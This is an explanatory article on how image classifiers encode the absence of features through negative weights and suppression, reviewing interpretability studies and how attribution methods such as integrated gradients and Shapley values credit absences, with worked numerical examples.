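# Evidence of absence and negative features in explanations of neural networks

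## What does it mean for a model to use the absence of something?

A neural network can base a decision on something its input lacks. For example, a network that identifies dog breeds in photographs may score a picture higher for "Irish setter" because no part of the picture looks like a Sussex spaniel, another reddish-brown gundog. Most methods for explaining such networks pick out the things in the picture that raised the score. In their usual form, they don't show that the absence of spaniel features also raised it, and many also leave out whatever lowered it. Researchers in explainable AI disagree about how much these omissions matter.

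A neural network takes its input as numbers, such as the colour values of a photograph's pixels, and passes them through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds a constant called the bias. A larger incoming number raises the total if its weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Training sets the weights by running the network on many examples with known answers and adjusting each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

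Many networks then apply the ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), a function that keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 3 and 1, with weights of 0.5 and −2 and a bias of 1. Its total is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, so its activation is also 0.5. If the second input rises from 1 to 2, the total drops to −1.5 and the activation drops to zero.

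The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so they add up to 1. Raising the logit for one answer therefore lowers the probability of all the others.

A feature, or concept, is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a dog snout. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature. In real networks, a feature often corresponds to a mix of many neurons' activations, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

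In a sense the weights already explain every decision completely, but no person can follow millions of multiplications. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the aim of an explanation as a simplified version of the network's causal structure, simple enough for a person to use it to answer their question. How much to simplify depends on the person and the question. For example, an attribution method reduces the network to one number per pixel, which measures how much that pixel contributed to the score. Every explanation leaves something out, and the disagreement is over whether it is safe to leave out absences.

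### A score with a subtraction in it

The two dog breeds are an example from Hesse and colleagues, and a version with only two units is enough to show the problem. Let s be the activation of a unit that detects an Irish setter's snout, and p the activation of a unit that detects a Sussex spaniel's. The score for "Irish setter" is

y = s − p

so the weights are +1 and −1, and there is no bias. On a clear photograph of a setter, s = 2 and p = 0, and the score is 2. Now paste a spaniel's snout into a corner of the same photograph, so that p = 1.5. The score falls to 0.5, although the setter is still there and s hasn't changed.

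The zero for p matters to the decision on the original photograph, since any larger value would have lowered the score. Yet the image has no patch of pixels to outline for it. A list of contributions (each activation times its weight) doesn't show that it matters either. The list has 2 for the setter's snout and −1 × 0 = 0 for the spaniel's, and a unit that detects fire engines and has no connection to the score would get the same zero.

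This kind of subtraction also occurs in animals. Hesse and colleagues describe neurons in the fruit fly's visual system that are excited by rightward motion and inhibited by leftward motion. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so the subtraction makes these neurons respond differently to a predator than to an object that is only drifting right.

### When silence is evidence

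*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) argues that the popular motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false under quite ordinary conditions. This would help explain why a missing snout can count as evidence.

His argument needs only the rule for updating a probability. Let H be a hypothesis, say that the picture contains a spaniel, and let E be a piece of evidence for it, say that a spaniel detector fires. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of H once E has turned up:

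P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true. If E is more likely when H is true than when H is false, finding E raises the probability of H. Not finding E must then be less likely when H is true than when H is false, because the probabilities of finding and not finding E add up to 1 in either case. So not finding E lowers the probability of H.

By how much depends on the detector. Suppose that half of all pictures contain a spaniel, and that the detector fires by mistake on 10% of the pictures without one. If it catches 90% of spaniels and stays silent, the probability of a spaniel is

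(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.10

If it catches only 20% of them, the same calculation gives (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.47, so silence barely lowers the starting figure of 0.5.

| Share of spaniels the detector catches | Probability of a spaniel if it fires | Probability if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.47 |
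| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The 20% detector provides some evidence of a spaniel when it fires, but almost no evidence against one when it doesn't. A 10% detector would fire equally often with and without a spaniel, so it would provide no evidence either way.

Stephens attaches three conditions: the hypothesis must not already be certain, the evidence must really be more likely if the hypothesis is true, and the person reasoning must take account of everything else they know. In his example, finding no bear tracks in the snow outside a cabin is evidence that no bear came by, unless a friend in the cabin likes to cover tracks up. Not seeing tracks isn't evidence for someone who never looked outside either, because they had almost no chance of seeing any whether or not a bear came.

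The spaniel unit's activation p is zero when the dog's head is out of the frame, and also when the head is in plain view but belongs to a setter. Only the second zero is good evidence against a spaniel, because in the first case there was no head to check. The subtraction s − p treats the two cases alike, since p is the same in both. A network could distinguish them by learning another unit for "head visible" and combining it with the spaniel unit.

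A network can store the effect of a detector's silence in a bias. Evidence is easiest to add up in log-odds, the logarithm of P(H) / (1 − P(H)), where 0 means an even chance. For the 90% detector, firing adds ln(0.9 / 0.1), about +2.2, and silence adds ln(0.1 / 0.9), about −2.2. A neuron that receives 1 when the detector fires and 0 when it doesn't can reproduce both values with a weight of about 4.4 and a bias of about −2.2. When the detector is silent, the weight is multiplied by zero, so the whole effect comes from the bias, which is the same for every picture. An explanation that lists only weights times activations therefore gives the silence a value of zero, even though it lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.1.

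### Silence, opposition, suppression and encoded absence

People use "negative" and "absent" for at least four different situations inside a network, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion.

A unit's zero output can carry information about a picture without affecting the model's decision. For example, the fire-engine unit outputs zero on the setter photograph, but forcing it to output 5 would leave the setter score at 2.

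Opposite evidence is a negative value on an axis with two meaningful ends. For example, a unit that tracks sentiment in writing about films might be at +2 for a rave review, −2 for a harsh one and around 0 for a list of screening times. The −2 indicates hostility in the text rather than just a lack of praise, since the list of screening times also lacks praise but scores around 0.

Units of this sort need activations that can go below zero. A ReLU doesn't allow this, but other functions do, such as tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Hesse and colleagues point out that a network with such functions could also represent a concept's presence with positive values and its plain absence with negative ones, or the other way round. They leave the search for such cases to future work. A researcher therefore has to find out for each unit whether a negative activation means "the opposite" or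 "not there".

Suppression is what happens when the spaniel's snout goes into the corner of the photograph. Something present, with p = 1.5, lowers the score.

An encoded absence is the same connection on the photograph without the spaniel, where the score is higher because a concept that would have lowered it is missing. One weight of −1 produces both effects, and the picture determines which one occurs. A researcher who studies the setter score using only photographs of setters will rarely see any activity in p, and may well conclude that the spaniel unit is merely inactive.

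A negative weight isn't quite enough for an encoded absence. Hesse and colleagues add a second ingredient, a source of positive drive that keeps the unit active while the concept is missing. In the running example the setter's snout supplies it, and the effect of taking it away is easy to see if the score then goes through a ReLU:

| Picture | s | p | y = s − p | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
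| Setter only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Setter and spaniel | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spaniel only | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the setter is present, adding the spaniel visibly lowers the score. Without the setter, the score is zero whether or not the spaniel is there. Hesse and colleagues criticize methods that read activations only after the ReLU for this reason, since an inhibiting concept then looks just like an irrelevant one. Looking at the total before the ReLU solves the problem in a case like this.

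The positive input that keeps such a unit active can also come from an average over the previous layer or from a bias. For example, if p is the activation of a spaniel detector, a unit that computes 1 − p, followed by a ReLU, is active on every picture except those with a spaniel clearly in view. Even without negative weights, a concept can lower a unit's activation if the network rescales its activations to a fixed total, because raising all the other units then lowers that one. Softmax does this to the final scores.

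### The case for leaving absences out

Hesse and colleagues hold that a complete explanation has to cover both the presences and the absences that a network encodes. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) had reached a similar view in *Explanations based on the Missing*, drawing on the way people describe each other. For example, Steve might be described as the tall man with long hair who doesn't wear glasses. If the description left out the glasses, it would also fit Bob, who is tall and long-haired but wears them. In their medical example, cough, cold and fever are compatible with both flu and pneumonia, but the lack of sputum and chills points to flu. Doctors call such an absence a pertinent negative.

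One objection to explaining a model's output by what is absent is that every input lacks endlessly many things. The photograph of the setter also lacks a fire engine and a lighthouse. Philosophers who write about causation have long struggled with the same problem. If a plant died because the gardener failed to water it, then by the same test it died because the Queen of England failed to water it, and it is hard to say why only the gardener's failure counts. For networks the problem is also practical. A decomposition of a large language model may contain tens of millions of features, nearly all of them inactive on any given input, and researchers can read the result only because they ignore the inactive ones.

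Dhurandhar and colleagues ask for a minimal set of missing things instead of the full list, just enough to separate the input from the closest alternative that the model would have classified differently. The description of Steve mentions glasses to distinguish him from Bob. This shortens the list but makes the explanation depend on the alternative. If Steve were compared with a short man instead, the description wouldn't need to mention glasses. A causal test also shortens the list, since the absence of a fire engine doesn't count if adding one would leave the setter score unchanged. In a real network, though, few effects will be exactly zero, so someone still has to decide which are small enough to ignore.

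Someone can want an explanation to include absent features without wanting it to include features that suppress the answer. Dhurandhar and colleagues reason that a person who asks why the model chose an answer wants the evidence for that answer. The absence of a spaniel is evidence for "setter", so the explanation should include it. They consider evidence against "setter", such as a spaniel snout that is present and lowers the score, to be of secondary importance.

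The other objection is about readability, and some researchers have designed their models around it. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares patches of a photograph with prototypes, which are patches taken from training images. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matches a prototypical woodpecker head with a similarity of 6.5, and its wing matches a prototypical wing with 4.4. The model weights these similarities and sums them into a logit for the species. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 towards its own species and −0.5 towards every other, so resemblance to one species' prototype lowers the logits of the others. This pushes the prototypes towards parts that are distinctive of one species. The final stage of training then drives the negative weights towards zero, so the finished model depends less on a "negative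 reasoning process", in which a bird belongs to one species because it doesn't belong to another.

The negative weights help during training but are unwanted in the final model. Doing without them seems to reduce accuracy only modestly. On cropped photographs of birds, ProtoPNets scored between 3.5 percentage points below and 2.9 points above ordinary networks of the same type, although that comparison covers the whole prototype design and doesn't isolate the effect of the missing negative weights.

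*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) went further and prohibited all negative weights in the last layer. A reader can treat the resulting model as a scoring sheet that gives points for each part present and deducts none. If a photograph contains no part that the model has a prototype for, every score stays near zero, so the model can return no answer, whereas an ordinary classifier would have to pick a class.

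Absences can still matter when a model has no negative weights. If a classifier's only two classes are "setter" and "spaniel", with logits s and p, softmax makes the probability of "setter" e^s / (e^s + e^p), which falls as p rises. The absence of a feature that would raise only p therefore leaves "setter" more probable than it would be if the feature were present.

e^s / (e^s + e^p) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − p))

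which contains the old subtraction. With s = 2 the probability is 0.88 when p = 0 and 0.62 when p = 1.5. PIP-Net drops the softmax once training is over, but choosing the class with the highest score is still a comparison. The positive-parts side has a fair reply here: the absence is perfectly visible to anyone who reads the spaniel's scoring sheet next to the setter's and finds it empty. That works well for two breeds. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, so the reader would have 199 other sheets to check.

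A class defined by an absence is a harder case. Nauta and colleagues use a small set of clip-art scenes with two classes, one for pictures that contain a sun or a dog and one for pictures that contain neither. They suggest that an easily readable model should learn one prototype for the sun and one for the dog. If the model has only those two prototypes and no negative weights or biases, a scene with neither object scores zero for both classes. A photograph of a bicycle also scores zero for both, and the model finds no parts in either picture.

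## Do image classifiers encode absences?

To recognize pictures that contain neither a sun nor a dog, a network could learn a unit whose activation is higher when both are missing. Hesse and colleagues define an encoded absence of this kind by an intervention. Take an input x, a unit and a concept, such as a spaniel's snout. The unit encodes the absence of the concept in the context of x if adding the concept lowers the unit's activation:

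activation(x with the concept) < activation(x without it)

Correlation alone doesn't meet this definition. Suppose a unit is usually inactive on pictures of forests, but pasting a tree into a picture never changes its activation. The unit doesn't encode the absence of trees. The definition applies to one input at a time, so a unit can encode an absence in one picture but not in another. The concept can be any family of input patterns that affect the unit in the same way. Hesse and colleagues normally look for families a person would recognize, but the definition doesn't require this.

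The recipe for such a unit, a negative weight plus a source of positive drive, is as old as artificial neurons. In the networks that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943, units are either on or off, and a unit for "not a" has the same two parts. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) gives its formula as

output = q × (1 − a)

where q is a source that is always 1 and a is an inhibitory input. Together with a unit for AND, this is enough to build any rule that turns yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. But some rules would need a number of units that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the construction doesn't explain how a network would learn them. The construction in Hesse and colleagues also proves only that encoded absences are possible, so they went on to look for them in working networks.

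### A motion detector and a green pixel

The fruit fly's motion-sensitive neurons gave Hesse and colleagues a test case with a known answer. They modelled a small network on the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a standard account of how insects sense motion, and set its weights by hand. The network receives two consecutive video frames. Its first layer compares neighbouring pixels across the frames and produces two numbers at each position, L for left-to-right motion and R for right-to-left motion. Its second layer combines them into two outputs, which the network then averages over the whole picture:

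one-way output = L − R

two-way output = 0.5L + 0.5R

If a sequence has only left-to-right motion, say L = 1 and R = 0, the one-way output is 1 and the other output is 0.5. If it also has right-to-left motion, so that L = R = 1, the one-way output is 0 and the other is 1. The larger output therefore identifies the type of sequence. The weight of −1 on R makes the one-way output encode the absence of right-to-left motion.

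Two standard explanation methods did not reveal that weight. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, scored the pixels of the left-to-right sequence and highlighted the movement. Feature visualization, which searches for the inputs that activate a unit most, returned a patch with left-to-right motion. Both results are correct, but a unit that computed L alone would have produced the same ones.

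Hesse and colleagues then searched for the input that makes a unit's total as low as possible. They used the total before the activation function, where suppression is still visible. The search can go through existing images, or start from noise and adjust the pixels step by step. For the one-way output, it found right-to-left motion. For the two-way output, the lowest value was zero, so nothing in the data suppressed that output. Attribution on the two-way sequence also revealed the suppression, as negative scores on the right-to-left motion. Hesse and colleagues think earlier researchers who minimized activations treated it as a technical variant and never connected it with absent concepts.

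The other small network learned its weights through training. The pictures were 32 × 32 pixels and black except for 8 to 12 pixels in red, blue or a mix of the two. Half of them also had one green pixel, and the network had to tell the two groups apart. It learned one channel that responded to red and blue and another that responded to green. The output for "no green pixel" weighted the red-and-blue channel positively and the green channel negatively.

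For example, suppose each red or blue pixel adds 1 to a total and a green pixel subtracts 13. The total lies between 8 and 12 without a green pixel and between −5 and −1 with one, so the sign of the total gives the class. Similarly, the real output averaged 0.22 on pictures without a green pixel and fell to −0.11 when Hesse and colleagues added one.

The subtraction works as a logical NOT only on pictures like the ones in training. In the example, a picture with 20 red pixels and a green one would total 7 and be put in the wrong class. An entirely black picture has no green pixel either, but the trained network had no biases, so both outputs would be zero. The same problem occurred with the clip-art scene that had neither a sun nor a dog.

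For the "no green pixel" output, the standard methods highlighted the red and blue pixels. These pixels do raise the output, but both classes contain equally many of them, so they don't distinguish the classes. The search for the least-activating patch returned the green pixel. Hesse and colleagues also tried a counterfactual method, which looks for the smallest swap between two pictures that changes the answer. It picked out the green pixel too, but didn't show whether the network relied on its presence, its absence or both.

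The output for "green pixel" had the opposite weights, positive from green and negative from red and blue. By the definition, it encodes the absence of red pixels, although their number is irrelevant to the class. So a unit can encode an absence that is useless for the task. The network was small enough that training sometimes failed, and the results come from the best of five runs.

### Curves and dog heads

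Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already found negative weights in a full-sized classifier, InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, they studied the weights between its individual units to try to work out what each connection was for. The network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that include about a hundred dog breeds. Units that detect a curve in one orientation receive positive weights from simpler detectors for similar orientations and negative weights from those for opposing orientations. The network also has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The two pathways inhibit each other over three layers, which sharpens the contrast between them, and then both feed into units that respond to a dog head facing either way.

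Some units in the same network respond to areas without colour. Nearly all of their large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so they encode an almost pure absence, roughly "none of these colours".

Olah and colleagues chose circuits they found interesting, so their examples don't show how common such inhibition is. By their own account, their evidence that the same circuits form in other networks is anecdotal.

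### Patches pasted into photographs

To measure how common encoded absences are, Hesse and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers. VGG19 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, which apply the same sets of weights at every position in a picture. Each set forms a channel, whose activation here is an average over all positions. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and passes information between them.

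For each unit in the last layer before classification, the researchers found the 100 photographs that activated it most. They then slid a 48 × 48 pixel window over ImageNet's validation photographs to find the eight patches that activated the unit least, and pasted one of these into a random corner of each of the 100 photographs. As a control, they pasted in random patches, which cover the same area and leave similar edges. They also pasted in the patches that activated the unit most.

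| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least-activating patch | Most-activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, the least-activating patches lowered the mean activation by 2.04, about seven times as much as random patches did. The drop in ResNet-50 was 0.15, compared with 0.02 for random patches, and the drop in the transformer was 0.10, compared with 0.04. The transformer's figures are negative because Hesse and colleagues recorded the lowest value among its squares. They did this because the unit that summarizes the whole picture hardly reacted to small patches.

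The effect varies with depth. In ResNet-50's first block, the mean activation was 0.07 with random patches and 0.02 with least-activating ones. The gap was proportionally much smaller in the middle blocks (0.45 versus 0.38 and 0.24 versus 0.18) and widened again in the last. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the middle layers mostly build features from parts that are present, while ruling things out is more useful in the last layers.

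Averaging may explain part of the drop in the convolutional networks. The averages include negative values (VGG19's mean fell to −0.38 with 64 × 64 patches), so a patch that produces negative values in its own corner lowers the average even if the channel responds to the dog in the middle exactly as before. ResNet-50 itself applies a ReLU before it averages, so some of those negative values may never reach its classifier.

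A better test is whether the patches change the network's classification. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues took the most important channel in the last layer and pasted its eight least-activating patches along the photograph's border. The classification changed for 84% of photographs, compared with 8% for random patches. But a pasted patch of another breed also adds evidence for that breed, so they repeated the test with each unit's activation capped at its original value, which meant the patches could only suppress activations. The classification then changed for 8.2% of photographs, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

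Suppression alone therefore changes some answers, but most of the 84% seems to have come from what the patches added. Hesse and colleagues consider 8.2% conservative because they chose the patches using only one channel per photograph.

They also looked at what the suppressing patches depict. They picked channels in ResNet-50 that contribute strongly to a particular class. For each channel, they compared the patches from that class that activated it most with the patches from all classes that activated it least. One channel that matters for "Border Collie" was most active on parts of Border Collies and least active on parts of Leonbergers, another long-haired breed. This is the same pattern as in the example of the Irish setter and the Sussex spaniel, but here the network learned it by itself.

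This part of the study is qualitative. Hesse and colleagues show three channels, and for each they hand-picked three of the eight least-activating patches. For two of the channels, the full set of eight contains several different concepts. Hesse and colleagues argue that pairs of related classes would be unlikely to keep turning up by chance among 1,000 classes. This is reasonable, but a count over all channels would be more convincing.

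They also suggest that such channels make a classifier more robust, since the lack of Leonberger features could help it recognize a Border Collie whose snout is partly hidden. The lack of a feature helps only when the part of the dog that would show it is visible, and the same limit applied to the dog whose head was out of the frame.

### "Water and not blue"

An older method produces explanations that contain the word NOT, and they are easy to mistake for encoded absences. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognize scenes. For each unit, they marked the pixels where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then looked for a logical formula, made of concepts that people had labelled in the pictures, that picked out the same pixels. The score for a formula is

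overlap = pixels marked by both / pixels marked by either

The researchers couldn't try every formula, so they kept the ten best at each step and extended those. The formula they found for one unit was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. Ten of those 88 had the form "this and not that".

A formula includes a NOT when that improves its overlap with the unit's strong activations. Suppose the water in a set of pictures covers 100 pixels, 40 of them blue, and a unit is strongly active on exactly the other 60. The formula "water" scores 60/100, or 0.6, and "water and not blue" scores 60/60, or 1. But the unit may have no negative weight from any blue detector, because a unit that detects murky green water would get the same formula.

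Hesse and colleagues included these formulas in their patch test. For the channels whose formula contained a NOT, they pasted in a patch showing the excluded concept. These patches suppressed the channels no more than random patches did. In VGG19 the mean activation was 2.51 with the excluded concepts and 2.53 with random patches, and in ResNet-50 it was 0.15 with both.

The result is weaker evidence against Mu and Andreas than it looks, because their formulas apply pixel by pixel. A blue patch in the corner of a photograph doesn't change the colour of the water elsewhere, so "water and not blue" is still true of every pixel where it was true before. Mu and Andreas ran a more relevant test by turning the water itself blue, and several networks switched their answer from "swimming hole" to "grotto". But this also removed the water's old colour, so the switch could mean either that blue inhibits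 the unit or that the old colour excited it.

Mu and Andreas also applied the method to text, in a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. One of its units was active when the word "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. The NOT in this unit's formula does refer to something missing from the input, although the formula still describes only when the unit is active. They warn against treating such explanations as causal proof in high-stakes cases.

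### How much the definition lets in

Nearly every unit that Hesse and colleagues tested meets their definition of encoding an absence. The least-activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in the transformer. Hesse and colleagues take this as evidence that encoded absence is a systematic property of image classifiers. One would also expect this result because their definition is weak and counts any negative influence of any pattern.

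Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that slightly more than half the weights in ImageNet classifiers are negative. With so many negative weights, some patch will lower almost any unit's activation, and the test searches for those patches. Most units in an untrained network with random weights would probably pass the test too.

Hamblin and colleagues also doubt that the inputs with the lowest totals are the right ones to study. A ReLU outputs zero whether the total is −1 or −50, so the difference doesn't affect later layers. They think inhibition matters on images that would otherwise activate the unit. To find such images, they multiply each activation in an earlier layer by the unit's gradient (how strongly a small change in that activation would affect the unit) and add up the positive and negative products separately. They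 call images where both sums are large in magnitude "maximally tense". For a curve detector in InceptionV1, some of these images show a curve in the preferred orientation in one place and an opposing curve in another.

The patch test partly answers this objection. Hesse and colleagues start from photographs that strongly activate the unit and add something that inhibits it, in effect constructing tense images.

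A harder problem for the claim is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Suppose two neurons hold three unrelated features, wheels, whiskers and windows, as directions 120 degrees apart. If a picture contains only whiskers, at strength 1, the reading along the wheel direction is cos 120° = −0.5. By the definition, the wheel direction encodes the absence of whiskers. Adding whiskers to a picture of a wheel does lower the reading from 1 to 0.5, but this happens because two neurons can't hold three perpendicular directions, and whiskers needn't be evidence against wheels.

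Hamblin and colleagues produced this kind of interference in small networks trained to output the absolute values of six independent inputs. With 12 hidden units, each output received excitation from its own input and nothing from the others. With 10, 8 or 6 hidden units, the outputs also received excitation from unrelated inputs, and inhibition that cancelled it. Some computations need inhibition even when the network has plenty of hidden units. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of a and b" as (a OR b) − (a AND b), which is 1 − 1 = 0 when both are present.

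In a real classifier, nobody knows in advance which inhibition is necessary and which is a by-product of crowding. Hamblin and colleagues found signs of crowding in the deeper layers of InceptionV1, where the same photographs strongly excited and inhibited many features at once. Some photographs ranked among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 features they sampled, though most of these showed a single clear object, such as a dog's face or an emergency vehicle. Hesse and colleagues reply that a unit that mixes several concepts is harder to interpret but still encodes absences, and that their definition works equally well for directions. Their argument supports the claim that suppression is common, but doesn't show how much of it helps the network rule things out. Most of their ImageNet measurements also come from the last layer, where crowding is likely to be severe.

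### Whether people can make sense of the suppressing images

Least-activating images are useful in an explanation only if people can understand them. Hamblin and colleagues showed 48 participants six image patches that strongly activated a feature in InceptionV1. The participants then picked, from nine new patches, the one they thought activated the feature most and then the one they thought activated it least. They identified the most-activating patch well at all three depths tested, but they were significantly better at identifying the least-activating patch in the first layer than in the middle and late layers. In the first layer, the least-activating pattern is roughly the most-activating one with its colours reversed, such as black above orange instead of orange above black. In the later layers, the pairing of most- and least-activating patterns seemed arbitrary. The pairing of a Border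 Collie with a Leonberger may therefore be unusually easy to understand.

Recordings from monkeys suggest that the images that suppress a neuron can still resemble one another. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, trained networks to predict how individual neurons in two visual areas of the monkey brain respond to pictures. They then used the networks to find which of 1.2 million photographs should make each neuron fire most and least. Many of the neurons fire steadily even when the monkey looks at a blank grey screen, so their activity can fall as well as rise. For these neurons, the least-activating photographs resembled one another about as closely as the most-activating ones did, according to a model of human similarity judgments.

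This is compatible with the failure of Hamblin's participants, who had to guess the suppressing image from the exciting ones, because Karantzas and colleagues measured only whether the suppressing images resemble each other. A person who sees the suppressing images side by side may recognize what they share, even if they couldn't have guessed it from the exciting images. The steady firing also has the same role as the positive drive in an artificial network. In neurons that are nearly silent at rest, the models couldn't reliably pick out a least-activating image.

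### Inserted objects and ambiguous signs

The definition requires comparing a picture with and without a concept while everything else stays the same, which no one can do cleanly with a photograph. A pasted snout covers whatever was behind it and sits where a snout would not normally be. Hesse and colleagues concede that their patches only approximate the definition. The random patches control for covering and for edges, but not for how unusual it is to see a second dog's snout in a place like the sky.

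They checked the approximation on two sets of images where they could add the object properly. They generated the green-pixel pictures from scratch, and they added synthetic coloured stickers to real photographs of skin lesions. They could not do the same check on ImageNet photographs. In the green-pixel network, adding the pixel properly and pasting in a patch each lowered the output from 0.22 to −0.11. In a classifier trained on the skin photographs, adding the sticker properly lowered the output from −0.06 to −0.73, and pasting in a patch lowered it to −0.98. Pasting therefore moved the output in the right direction in both cases, but it overstated the effect by more than a third in the skin-lesion case.

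Negative activations, which functions such as tanh allow, are another source of doubt. They may represent a concept's presence, in which case the least-activating images would show what the unit detects rather than what suppresses it. Hesse and colleagues accept this and recommend examining such units more closely before drawing conclusions or correcting a model. They add that GELU, a common activation function in transformers, is a smoothed version of ReLU and allows the same kinds of encoded absence.

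That reply may not cover the units measured in ViT-B/16. Each of the transformer's layers contains a GELU, but the 768 values in the last layer reach the classifier without passing through another one, so positive and negative values can each raise or lower a class's score. When the mean falls from −0.14 to −0.24, an unwanted concept may have reduced the activation of some units, while others may have moved towards negative values that have their own meaning.

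## What can signed attributions say about something that is not there?

Many attribution methods give each input feature a signed score, positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. In a photograph of an Irish setter and a spaniel, such a method can give the spaniel's snout a negative score for "Irish setter". A photograph of the setter alone has no spaniel's snout to score, so the method has to assign any credit for the snout's absence to other features. Whether it assigns such credit at all depends mostly on what it compares the photograph with.

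### How the main methods assign signs

The simplest method is gradient times input. It multiplies the value of each feature x_i by the gradient of the output F with respect to that feature:

score_i = x_i × ∂F/∂x_i

Suppose for now that s and p are the input features. The gradients of y = s − p are the weights, so the scores on the setter photograph equal the contributions from before, which were 2 for the setter's snout and 0 for the missing spaniel.

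Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this product a reasonable starting point, since people who work with linear models routinely check coefficient times value. But it can fail in a network with a ReLU, such as their example F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets an attribution of zero even though the output is 1.

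Their own method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of whatever the real input contains. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in the feature:

score_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i along the line

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so x gets a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Some researchers average over many baselines instead of using one. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the scores then add up to the output minus the mean output on the baselines.

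Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output and works backwards. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed to its total. In the basic form, unit i receives from unit j

(a_i × w_ij / total_j) × relevance_j

where a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ij is the weight between them. On the photograph with both dogs, the total and the relevance are both 0.5, so s receives 2 and p receives −1.5. The method is equivalent to comparing every unit with a reference activation of zero, according to Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. An inactive unit therefore receives nothing.

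Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It reveals the features' values one at a time, records how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages over all possible orders:

score_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features that don't include i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the values in S are known. The scores add up to the actual output minus the average output. For a linear model with independent features, the sum reduces to

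score_i = w_i × (x_i − average of x_i)

(Lundberg and Lee's printed version starts the sum from the model's bias, but in general the scores only add up if it starts from the average output.)

With a ReLU, the methods no longer agree. In the photograph of the spaniel alone, s = 0, p = 1.5 and the score after the ReLU is 0. If the baseline is the setter photograph, which has a score of 2, the difference to explain is −2.

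| Method | Score for s | Score for p | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.14 | −0.86 | −2 |
| Shapley value | −1.25 | −0.75 | −2 |

Gradient times input doesn't use the baseline, and it returns zeros because the total is −1.5, where the ReLU is flat. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can change. If the setter's snout disappears first, the output falls by the full 2 points. If the spaniel's snout appears first, the output falls by 1.5 points, and removing the setter's snout then lowers it by the remaining 0.5. With this baseline, the missing setter's snout therefore gets a larger negative score than the spaniel's snout that is in the picture.

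### How the baseline gives credit to an absence

Suppose s averages 1 and p averages 0.5 over a set of dog photographs, and the two vary independently. The average score is then 0.5. On the setter photograph, the Shapley value of the setter's snout is 1 × (2 − 1) = +1, and that of the missing spaniel is −1 × (0 − 0.5) = +0.5. These two values and the average of 0.5 add up to the score of 2. Gradient times input gave the missing spaniel an attribution of 0, because it in effect compares p with zero, and p is zero.

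| Picture | s | p | Gradient times input (s, p) | Shapley value (s, p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter only | 2 | 0 | 2, 0 | +1, +0.5 |
| Setter and spaniel | 2 | 1.5 | 2, −1.5 | +1, −1 |
| Spaniel only | 0 | 1.5 | 0, −1.5 | −1, −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | −1, +0.5 |

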